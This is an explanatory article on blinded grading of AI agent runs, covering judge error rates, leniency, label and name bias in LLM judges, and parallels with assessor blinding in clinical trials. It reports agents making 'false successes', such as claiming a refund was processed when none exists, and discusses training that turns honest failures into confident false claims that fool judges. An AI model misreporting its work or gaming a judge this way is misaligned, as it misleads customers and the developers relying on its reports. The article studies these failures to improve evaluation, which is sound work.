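# Blinded grading of AI agent runs and the biases of human and model judges

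## Agent runs, judges and what a verdict can get wrong

In blinded grading of AI agent runs, a judge decides whether an AI agent completed its task without the judge knowing which agent, or which version of it, did the work. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Developers grade agents to compare models, pick examples for further training, and find out whether training helped. The judge may be a person, a program, a language model or another agent. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes favour one agent over another, so a developer can take the resulting difference in grades for progress.

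### What a run contains

Researchers call the full record of one attempt at a task a trajectory or run. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents a web agent's run as the sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation of the web page, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning the agent gave for that action. In a customer-service run, the observations and actions include messages to the customer, calls to the company's booking tools, and whatever those tools returned.

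*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund to the customer's card, when the airline's database has no record of a refund.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which is everything that happened during the attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. The refund run's transcript is reassuring because its last message reads like a success, but its outcome is bad.

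Outcome grading checks only whether the end state matches the request. Process grading checks whether the steps were sound, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity and made sure the fare allowed a refund. An agent that pays a refund without doing either may pass on outcome and fail on process. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". According to Advani, the paper found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, had counted as successes.

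Anthropic nevertheless advises developers to grade what the agent produced more often than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes nobody foresaw. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, likewise lets the agent look things up in any order and recover from a failed call, provided the final state is right. Lù and colleagues asked their experts about side effects and pointless repetition as well as success, but used success as the main criterion for testing judges.

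### Who or what judges

The cheapest judge is a programmed check, which for the refund run is a database query. In τ-bench, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a program compares the final database with a target state. Its successor, τ²-bench, also checks what the agent told the customer. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which borrows τ²-bench's scoring, the program replays the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database. A run passes only if its final database is identical to that copy and the agent told the customer every required fact. In *AppSci-Bench*, a language model also scores compliance with the airline's policy, but that score does not count toward the result.

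This kind of check is fast and repeatable, but it can be wrong. Cao and colleagues describe a customer whose basic economy ticket could not be cancelled or changed. The agent correctly refused to do either, then got explicit confirmation and booked the customer a new flight, which the policy permits. The check failed the run because the database had changed at all.

On web tasks, official rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. On WebArena, a collection of tasks on self-hosted websites, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o was 42.3% according to the experts, 25.6% by the rule-based check, and 50.0% according to a language model that read the runs.

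Human judges read the run and give a verdict. Researchers often use these verdicts as the reference grade, which they treat as correct when testing another judge, though a state check can also provide it. Human grading is slow: in *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 runs of agents operating computers and phones. Three annotators read each run, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements.

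An LLM judge is a language model that reads a fixed record and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to judge, C is its accompanying context, and ŷ is the verdict. The verdict can depend only on x, C and what the model already knows. An LLM judge reading the refund run cannot query the airline's database. It may notice that the record contains no call to a refund tool, or it may accept the agent's claim.

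LLM judges sometimes misread the runs they grade. In one case from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, reported that it had found it, and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

An agent judge can open files, rerun code or query the database before it decides, so it could discover that the refund does not exist. You et al. find that the measured gains from such judges are uneven.

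A well-written programmed check avoids much of the trouble with judges, but somebody has to specify the right end state in advance, and for many tasks nobody can. A market scan or a scientific report, unlike a refund, has no definite end state. Anthropic points out that what counts as "comprehensive" or "well-sourced" depends on the purpose, that experts may disagree about it, and that the underlying material keeps changing. Even structured tasks have parts that a database cannot show, which is why *One Success Isn't Reliability* supplements its state comparison with a judge. Sun and colleagues also note that nobody can run a state check on stored runs whose live environment no longer exists. When a programmed check isn't possible, people have to grade the runs, or LLM judges if there are too many runs for people.

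### Counting the errors

A pass-or-fail judge can make two mistakes, rejecting a real success or accepting a real failure. Sun and colleagues measured both for 27 judges. In their collection 43% of the runs were real successes. Scaled to 100 runs and rounded, the results for GPT-4o as judge look like this:

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 42 | 1 | 43 |
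| Real failure | 18 | 39 | 57 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The true accept rate, s, is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 42 of 43, or 97%. The false accept rate, f, is the share of real failures that it passes, here 18 of 57, or 31% before rounding. The refund run belongs in the bottom row, and the judge's verdict determines its column. Counting the runs this judge passed gives a success rate of 60%, but the agents actually succeeded 43% of the time.

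Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the study, had an s of 91% and an f of 11%. On the same 100 runs, it would pass 39 of the successes and 6 of the failures. It would reject more successful runs than GPT-4o, but its total of 45 passes would be much closer to the true number of successes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls s the judge's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity, as in medical testing. It also describes the extreme case of a judge that passes every run. Both s and f are then 100%, and the judge reports complete success whatever the agent did. The small open model Qwen3-VL-30B came close to this on a set of 284 especially hard runs that Sun and colleagues put together, where it passed 98.8% of the successes and 98.5% of the failures.

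Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge can tell successful runs from failures. About 70% of the runs in the hard set are failures, so a judge that rejected every run without reading it would be right about 70% of the time, roughly as often as the best real judge, which scored 69.7%.

Research on judges often reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance (*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). In the table above, the judge and the reference agree on 81 of 100 runs. Two judges giving 43 and 60 passes at random would agree on about 49, so kappa is roughly 0.63. The correction for chance can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without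 Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, and found that an advertised agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It needs a graded score, which Advani gets from pass-or-fail judges by also asking each for its confidence. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that AUROC does not depend on any particular cut-off. A judge with a high AUROC can therefore still pass far too many runs because its cut-off is too low.

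### False success and honest failure

Advani sorts failed runs by what the agent claims at the end. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed the task, as in the refund run. In an honest failure, it admits that it could not, or hands the customer over to a person. Some closing messages do both or neither, and Advani counts those as ambiguous. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, the claim can be just the word "success" that the agent writes into a status field. Neither label depends on intent, so an agent that wrongly believes it issued the refund has still produced a false success. In the customer-service runs that Advani studied, over a third of the failures were false successes.

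A false success is a kind of run, while a false accept is an error in the verdict. The refund run is a false success whoever judges it, but there is a false accept only if a judge passes it. The cereal run led to a false accept without being a false success, because the agent claimed only to have found the product and the judge assumed it had bought it.

### Noise, leniency and bias

If the same judge reads the refund run ten times and passes it on four of them, its verdicts are noisy, meaning that they vary although the run hasn't changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. This figure includes sensitivity to order, because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between trials, and it probably overstates how much verdicts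 vary on clear cases, because the answers were closely matched. Sun and colleagues measured noise on agent runs more cleanly by rerunning the same judge on the same input. With moderate randomness in the judge's sampling, 6 to 9% of verdicts flipped, but overall accuracy barely changed. Such flips matter less to a researcher averaging over a thousand runs than to a developer who uses each verdict as a training label.

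Another fault is leniency, meaning a high false accept rate. A lenient judge may pass the refund run ten times out of ten, so repeating the grading does not fix the problem. Across all the judges that Sun and colleagues tested, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one; among the strongest judges the ratio was still about two to one. Adding judges helps little, because they tend to make mistakes on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one percentage point. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) instead defines leniency as the judge's average total minus the true total, so a judge that wrongly rejects as often as it wrongly accepts scores zero, even if its false accept rate is high.

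A judge is biased when its errors depend on something irrelevant to success, such as the order of the answers, the length of a report or the name of the model that wrote it. A biased judge can still be consistent, as one that always chose the first answer would be. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favoured answers according to their position.

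Leniency that falls equally on every agent is not bias in this sense, but when a judge's error rates differ between two agents, the difference is hard to tell from bias. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two other models' answers to biology questions and compared s − f, the margin by which a judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. The margin was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, which is close to marking at random. The judge may have responded to Gemma's way of writing, which would be bias, or Gemma's wrong answers may just have been harder to catch, in which case hiding the author's name would change nothing.

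## How judging errors turn into apparent gains from training

To find out whether training helped, a developer can run the agent on the same tasks before and after training, have a judge mark both sets of runs, and subtract the earlier pass rate from the later one. Even if both pass rates are somewhat wrong, the difference can be informative, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets. If the error rates differ, the measured pass rate can rise even when training did not improve the agent.

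### From real success to judged success

Let p be the share of runs that really succeed and q the share that the judge passes. With the true accept rate s and the false accept rate f, real successes contribute s·p to q, and wrongly accepted failures contribute f·(1 − p). Judged success is therefore

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Lee et al. and Fiedler both build on this formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, for example, describes the observed prevalence of a disease as the sum of the true cases that a test detects and the healthy people it wrongly flags. With GPT-4o's rates from the previous section (p = 0.43, s = 0.97, f = 0.31), the formula gives 0.59, which differs from the 60 passes in 100 only because of rounding.

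Let p be the agent's true success rate, f the share of failures the judge accepts, and s the share of successes it accepts. The judge overstates the success rate when its false accepts outnumber its false rejections, or f·(1 − p) > (1 − s)·p. The two errors cancel when p = f/(f + 1 − s). Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. It overstates the success rate of any agent that succeeds less than 75% of the time and understates it for any agent above that. For GPT-4o the threshold is about 91%, so it would overstate the success rate of nearly every agent that anyone is still trying to improve.

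### The same error rates in both arms

Write p₁ and q₁ for the agent before training, and p₂ and q₂ for the agent after it. If s and f are the same in both arms, the formula rearranges to q = f + (s − f)·p in each, and subtracting one from the other removes the lone f:

q₂ − q₁ = (s − f)·(p₂ − p₁).

The judged gain is the real gain multiplied by s − f. If the real gain is zero, the judged gain is also zero, no matter how lenient the judge is. If the real gain is positive, the judged gain is smaller, because s − f is below 1 for any imperfect judge. GPT-4o would turn a real gain of 10 percentage points into 6.6. Qwen3-VL-30B, which passed almost everything in Sun and colleagues' hard set, would turn a gain of 20 points into less than a tenth of a point. Only a judge that passes failures more often than successes would make a real gain look like a loss.

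A lenient judge can also hide part of a real gain and many of the remaining failures. Suppose a judge passes 95% of successful runs (s = 0.95) and 45% of failed ones (f = 0.45), and training raises an agent's true success rate from 40% to 60%. Judged success rises from 65% to 75%. The developer sees a gain of 10 points instead of 20, and believes the trained agent fails on 25% of its tasks when it fails on 40%.

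False accepts also distort relative improvement, while false rejections alone do not. A strict judge with s = 0.80 and f = 0 would report success rates of 32% before training and 48% after, so the trained agent would still appear to succeed 1.5 times as often. With the lenient judge, that ratio is 1.15. Limoncella, Grilli and colleagues (2024) make the same point about medical databases in *Addressing bias due to measurement error of an outcome with unknown sensitivity*. If an indicator has no false positives and misses cases equally in both groups, the ratio of the two risks is unbiased, but the difference between them is not.

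Epidemiologists call error non-differential when it is equally likely in the groups being compared, and differential when it isn't. They commonly expect non-differential error to pull an estimate towards "no effect". *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* applies this to trials that sort patients into responders and non-responders, much as a judge sorts runs into passes and failures. Non-differential misclassification makes the treatment look weaker than it is, provided the sorting errors are independent of other errors in the trial.

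That expectation concerns averages. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, distinguish bias, which is a tendency over many repetitions of a study, from the error in any one result. They simulated studies of 5,000 people in which an exposure doubled the risk of disease. In one scenario, the measurement missed 5% of exposed people and never counted an unexposed person as exposed. On average, this made the effect look slightly smaller, as expected, but in 46% of the 500 simulated studies the mismeasured data gave a larger effect than the correct data. Most of the overestimates were small.

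Their errors were in the exposure, not the outcome, but chance can skew a judge's results in the same way. Suppose each arm has 100 runs with exactly 40 real successes, and the judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.25 in both. If its mistakes are independent, the judged difference between the arms has a standard deviation of about 5 points. An apparent gain of 5 points would be unremarkable, even though the judge treats both arms alike and training had no effect. More runs would shrink this kind of false gain.

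More runs do not help if the error rates are only nearly equal. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples in which approximately non-differential error pushes the expected result away from "no effect". The paper advises against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts. Exact equality rarely follows when a judge reads runs from two versions of an agent.

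### Route one: the judge knows the arm

When the error rates may differ, the judged gain has three parts:

q₂ − q₁ = (s₁ − f₁)·(p₂ − p₁) + (s₂ − s₁)·p₂ + (f₂ − f₁)·(1 − p₂).

The first term is the real gain, shrunk as before. The other terms come from changes in how often the judge passes real successes and real failures, and they can be large even when the real gain is zero. The effect of a change in f is proportional to the share of runs that fail, so on hard tasks, where most runs fail, a small shift in leniency towards failures can change the apparent gain considerably.

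One way for the rates to differ is that the judge knows, or guesses, which arm a run comes from. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that training did nothing and the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks in both arms. The judge passes 95% of real successes throughout. When it knows that a run comes from the untrained agent, it passes 10% of failures. When it knows that the agent has been through training, it gives doubtful runs the benefit of the doubt and passes 25%. Judged success is then

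before: 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.44
after: 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.53.

The developer reports a gain of 9 points that does not exist. Even an honest judge can cause this error if it expects improvement and reads an ambiguous run favorably. The same thing happens in medicine. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) cites a large review which found that trials without proper blinding tend to show larger effects on subjective outcomes.

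### Route two: training changes what failures look like

The judge can also apply one fixed standard to both arms and still invent a gain, because the runs have changed. Consider a judge that passes 5% of honest failures and 45% of false successes. Training leaves the number of real successes at 40 in 100 but turns many of the honest failures into false successes. Again the numbers are illustrative:

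| | Runs before | Passed before | Runs after | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes (judge passes 95%) | 40 | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| Honest failures (judge passes 5%) | 45 | 2.25 | 15 | 0.75 |
| False successes (judge passes 45%) | 15 | 6.75 | 45 | 20.25 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 100 | 59 |

Judged success rises from 47 to 59, but actual success stays the same. For example, on a task where the agent used to tell the customer that it couldn't issue the refund, it now says that the money is on its way, but it still issues no refund. The overall false accept rate f has risen from 9 in 60 (15%) to 21 in 60 (35%), although the judge would give any particular run the same verdict as before.

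In the τ²-bench runs that Advani studied, false successes made up 13% to 79% of a model's failures, so the 25% and 75% in the example are within the range of existing models. However, these were different models, not one model before and after training. In a preliminary test that changed only the wording, Advani found that rewriting the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style flipped the verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. These results don't show whether a particular training method pushes an agent this way, which is an urgent question when a judge supplies the training reward.

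Doctors call a version of this problem the spectrum effect. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity can vary between groups of patients, for example with the severity of their disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, therefore urge care when comparing a test's performance across populations. A judge's f is likewise an average over the failures it grades, so an f measured on the untrained agent's runs may not hold for the trained agent's.

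In a medical trial, the treatment can change how easily doctors detect the outcome. Heng and Shaw discuss the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which randomly assigned men to the drug finasteride or a placebo. Among the 9,060 men in the final analysis, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 18.4% of the finasteride group and 24.4% of the placebo group. However, they found high-grade tumours, the more dangerous kind, in 6.4% of the finasteride group and 5.1% of the placebo group. The drug may prevent some cancers and promote worse ones, or it may make high-grade tumours easier to detect. Treatments can change the size of an organ or the pattern of a tumour, which can make disease easier or harder to find. Even a pathologist who didn't know which pill a patient took would find more of the tumours that the drug had made easier to detect.

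The finasteride puzzle has other possible explanations. *A tale of two trials* describes the same pattern in a second trial of this class of drug. It also describes a debate that includes the large number of participants missing from the final analysis, over 40% in each group of the finasteride trial. The finasteride trial is a useful example of the mechanism even if the mechanism turns out not to account for the result.

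### What blinding removes

Cochrane, whose handbook guides reviewers of medical trials, has them ask whether measurement of the outcome could differ between the groups and, separately, whether the person assessing the outcome knew who had received which treatment. There is also a case for separating these questions when grading agents.

1. If training produced no real gain, a judged gain can come only from chance or from a difference in s or f between the arms.
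2. A verdict can depend on the run itself and on what the judge believes about where the run came from.
3. So f can differ between the arms because the judge treats the same failures differently under different labels, because the arms contain different failures, or for both reasons. The same holds for s and the real successes.
4. Blinding hides the label and leaves the run as it was.
5. Blinding therefore removes the effect of the label but not the effect of different runs.

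The third premise can be made exact. Let F(runs, label) be the share of an arm's failures that the judge would pass under a given label. Then the difference in false accept rates splits into two parts:

label effect = F(after, "after") − F(after, "before")
failure effect = F(after, "before") − F(before, "before").

The label effect and the failure effect add up to f₂ − f₁, because the middle quantity cancels. The label effect (route one) is the difference between verdicts on the same failures under different labels. The failure effect (route two) is the difference between verdicts on different failures under the same label. Blinding reduces the label effect to zero if the judge also forms no belief about the label, but it does not change the failure effect.

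Suppose the judge from the table also knew which arm each run came from and favored the trained agent, passing an extra 10% of its failures. The judge's f for that arm would be 45%, and judged success would be 65%. Blinding would lower judged success to 59%, still above the untrained agent's 47%, even though training had improved nothing. The developer would have removed a third of the false gain and might well trust the rest more because the comparison was blinded.

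The fourth premise is the weakest, because a judge may work out from a run which arm it came from. If every trained run ends with the same cheerful summary, a person who reads two hundred of them will probably notice, and may start to favour the runs they think come from the new version. Removing the label then leaves part of route one in place. Deleting the summaries would help to hide the arm, but the judge may need them, since what the agent told the customer is part of what it did. So the argument supports only the claim that blinding protects against route one to the extent that the judge cannot guess the arm.

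Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B using blinded judges, whose prompt described each answer as a student's reasoning and named no model. On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). Most of the reversal came from how Mistral judged correct answers, passing 99% of Qwen's but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma 4 31B, acting as judge, also put Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points, so favouritism towards a judge's own model family can't be the explanation. On maths questions the models were practically tied, yet both judges put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

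This evidence is indirect because Fiedler compared two different models on multiple-choice questions, not one agent before and after training on long tasks. The judges also assessed whether the reasoning led to the right answer, while the reference grade depended only on the letter the model chose, so some of their "errors" may be fair criticism of poor reasoning behind a right answer. But the results show that hiding the model's name does not guarantee equal error rates.

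### Hard cases

Training may well make an agent both better and more confident. Suppose the judge is the same as in the table, real success rises from 40 to 60 runs in 100, and three quarters of the remaining failures are now false successes. The judge passes 57 of the successes, 0.5 of the 10 honest failures and 13.5 of the 30 false successes, for a total of 71. The judged gain is 24 points, close to the real gain of 20 only because two errors partly cancel. With the original mix of failures, the judge would have reported a gain of only 16 points, and the changed mix added 8. Meanwhile, the number of customers who wrongly believe their problem is solved has doubled from 15 to 30.

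A failure effect doesn't require the agent to become more persuasive. Suppose training fixes 30 of the 45 honest failures and changes nothing else. Real success rises from 40 to 70, leaving 15 honest failures and the same 15 false successes. The judge's f rises from 15% to 25% because most of the failures that were easy to recognise are gone. Judged success rises from 47 to 74, a gain of 27 points compared with a real gain of 30. An error rate measured before training would now be too low, which is a reason to check a sample from each arm by hand when correcting a judge's figures.

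Differential error can also work against the trained agent. A judge who suspects that training taught the agent to game its tests might grade its runs more strictly. For example, real success might rise from 40% to 50% while the judge passes 95% of real successes and 25% of failures for the untrained agent, but only 90% and 10% for the trained one. Judged success then falls from 53% to 50%, so the developer may discard training that worked. If blinding makes the judge apply the untrained agent's rates to both agents, judged success rises by 7 points, which is the real gain of 10 points multiplied by 0.70, the difference between 0.95 and 0.25.

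Harshness can also come from the runs themselves. Cochrane describes a placebo-controlled trial in which a new drug causes severe headaches. The headaches lead to more brain scans, which reveal more symptomless tumours, although the drug doesn't cause tumours. Similarly, a trained agent that keeps fuller records of its work might be graded more harshly because the records give a judge, blinded or not, more places to find faults, including faults that don't affect the outcome.

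Blinding can move a result further from the truth when a judge's errors would otherwise cancel. Suppose the agent whose judged success rose from 47 to 59 without any real change had been graded by a judge who knew which runs came after training, and who was suspicious enough to pass only 15% of the trained agent's failures. That judge would have reported 47 both times, correctly showing no improvement, and blinding it would create the false gain of 12 points. Something like this cancellation happens in practice. When Mistral Large marked law questions for Fiedler, it put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72% and Qwen 2.5's at 70%, more than double their true accuracies of 33% and 31%. Yet the judged gap between the models was 2.5 points and the true gap 2.6. With s − f below 0.2 for both models, uniform error would have shrunk that gap to less than half a point, and Fiedler attributes the near-perfect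 match to coincidence. A developer cannot tell from the verdicts alone that two errors have cancelled, so the possibility is a poor reason to leave a judge unblinded.

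## What blinding hides and how knowledge of the source changes verdicts

A clinical trial is blinded when people involved do not know who received which treatment. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* lists three groups that researchers may blind: the participants, the clinicians who treat them, and the research team, including whoever assesses the outcome. When developers grade agent runs, the judge is the outcome assessor.

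A judge is blind to a fact if nothing the judge receives depends on that fact, except for traces the fact has left in the run itself. If we write the verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the run and C is the accompanying context, blinding removes the fact from C and leaves x unchanged. For example, a developer would delete the note "checkpoint 2, after training" and keep every message, tool call and tool result.

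A fact hidden by blinding must also be irrelevant to whether the run succeeded, because hiding evidence makes judges worse. *trajectory-judge* (2026) used agent runs with faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the reply could not tell these runs from their fault-free originals, and scored 0 on a measure of how well it separated them. A judge that saw every step and was instructed to check each one scored 1.00.

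Cochrane asks its reviewers to check whether a trial intended its assessors to be blind and, separately, whether the blinding worked. If a developer deletes the model's name from the file header but leaves in a greeting where the agent introduces itself by name, the intended blinding fails.

Several kinds of information are worth keeping from a judge:

- the model's name, because the judge may have an opinion of that model, or may be that model;
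- the training stage, because the judge may expect a later version to be better, or suspect it of having learned to game the test;
- the hypothesis, because a judge who hears that training was meant to stop false claims will probably look harder for them;
- the consequences of the verdict, such as a product release or another round of training;
- other judges' scores, including any score that an earlier version of the same work received.

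Blinding can be partial. A judge who sees no names or training stages may still have heard that the product will ship on Friday if the result is good.

Randomizing the order of runs is a separate precaution from blinding. In side-by-side comparisons, it keeps a judge's preference for whichever run comes first from always helping the same agent, but the judge still isn't blind if the names are attached.

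Even when file names are anonymous, a folder path or timestamp may still reveal the source of a run. Code names can also show the judge which runs came from the same agent. If every run from the trained agent is labeled "agent B", the judge can form a view of agent B over the first ten runs and apply it to the next ninety, even without knowing that agent B is the trained one.

Blinding limits what a judge knows, which is a separate matter from whether the judge is independent. An outside auditor with no stake in the product may still know which runs came after training. The engineer who trained the agent may grade runs without knowing their source, which makes the engineer blind but hardly independent.

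### The same patients, assessed twice

The most direct evidence that blinding matters comes from medical trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, both kinds of assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, in all or nearly all of the same patients.

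For each trial they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and one from the unblinded assessments, then divided the unblinded ratio by the blinded one. An odds ratio is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors put a treatment's odds ratio at 0.80, unblinded assessors would on average put it at about 0.51. Results for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

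In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed this difference. In a trial with 50 patients and 20 failures in each group, for example, the odds ratio is 1. If an assessor reclassifies three of the treated failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.77 and the useless treatment looks helpful.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with data. Most of their disagreements evidently cancelled out, but the few that didn't were enough to distort the result. For the same reason, agreement between blinded and unblinded judges on most agent runs doesn't show that the unblinded judges are safe to use.

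Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, but the difference was larger in the treated group (421 against 649, or 35% fewer) than in the control group (563 against 686, or 18% fewer). If the blinded verdicts are correct, the unblinded assessors had a higher false accept rate in the treated group, which is the label effect described in the previous section.

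For outcomes on a scale, such as a severity score, unblinded assessors in 16 trials overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40), according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the exaggeration was about 68%, though the margin was very wide (14% to 230%). By 2024, researchers had found 66 trials that allowed a comparison of blinded and unblinded assessment. In the main pooled analysis of 43 of them, lack of blinding exaggerated the odds ratio by 29% on average (8% to 45%).

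Comparisons between different trials, some with blinded assessors and some without, give less clear results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four such analyses and found no average difference (ratio 1.01, 0.90 to 1.13). Those analyses mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which an assessor's hopes can hardly change. This mixing can't fully explain the result, because *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no average difference for subjective outcomes alone (1.01, 0.92 to 1.11). However, it covered side effects, and an assessor who hopes that a drug works may have no particular hopes about its side effects.

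The within-trial comparisons deserve more weight because both kinds of assessor judge the same patients, while trials with and without blinding differ in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* likewise rates the within-trial evidence on yes-or-no outcomes as moderate certainty and the between-trial evidence as low certainty. But trials with both kinds of assessor are unusual. Of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 21 trials, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had clearly subjective outcomes, so we can't assume that 36% or 29% is the typical effect of using an unblinded assessor.

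### Names and authors

An LLM judge is easier to experiment on than a doctor. A doctor who has seen the label can't forget it, so these trials mostly needed a second assessor. A model can grade a text under one label, then grade the same text under another label in a fresh conversation. Over enough repetitions, any difference must come from the label.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one short blog post each for ten titles. All three models then judged the 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of swapped names. Posts labelled "Claude" tended to do better, whichever model wrote them, and posts labelled "Gemini" tended to do worse. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when it saw no names, but 11% when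 it saw the true ones. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were labelled correctly and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's.

The largest swings in these votes were about 50 percentage points, while scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 points. These results come from only ten titles. Votes for the best post are also easy to change if the posts are about equally good, so the 50-point swings probably overstate how much a name would affect a pass-or-fail verdict on a clear case.

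Newer judges that score one text at a time show much smaller average effects. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four documents he had written and changed only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with a human name or no name, an AI model's name lowered the average score by 0.09 when GPT was the judge and by 0.20 when Gemini was, and raised it by 0.12 when Claude was.

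The effects on individual documents were larger than these averages. When the file name credited Claude instead of a rival model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.56 lower and another 0.75 higher. Like random flips, these swings matter most to a developer who uses single verdicts as training labels.

How the name reaches the judge also seems to matter. In a small check with one document, including Claude's name in the prompt raised Claude's score by 0.69, but the name lowered the score by 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file instead. This is a reason to be cautious about agent judges, which open files themselves and see the file names.

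Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that showing model judges the names of the models they were ranking had almost no effect on how much they favored their own answers. Eight models answered 200 medical questions and then ranked all eight answers, once with the names hidden and once with them shown. With names hidden, a judge placed its own answer 1.24 positions higher than the other judges placed that same answer. With names shown, the gap was 1.15 positions. Showing the names therefore slightly reduced the preference, and hiding them did not remove it.

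Names could still bias verdicts, because the measure only compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' ranking of that answer. If all eight judges had moved Claude up two places on seeing its name, the measure would not have changed. Saraf and colleagues found roughly that pattern, with all three judges favouring the same name. Labels can also bias scores without naming any model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) shifted scores just by calling work the judge's own or another's.

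Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of sources. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges. The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

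In one case, Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The judge was assessing whether the statement suited its supposed author. A judge of agent runs could similarly assess whether a run is good for an early checkpoint instead of whether the customer got the refund.

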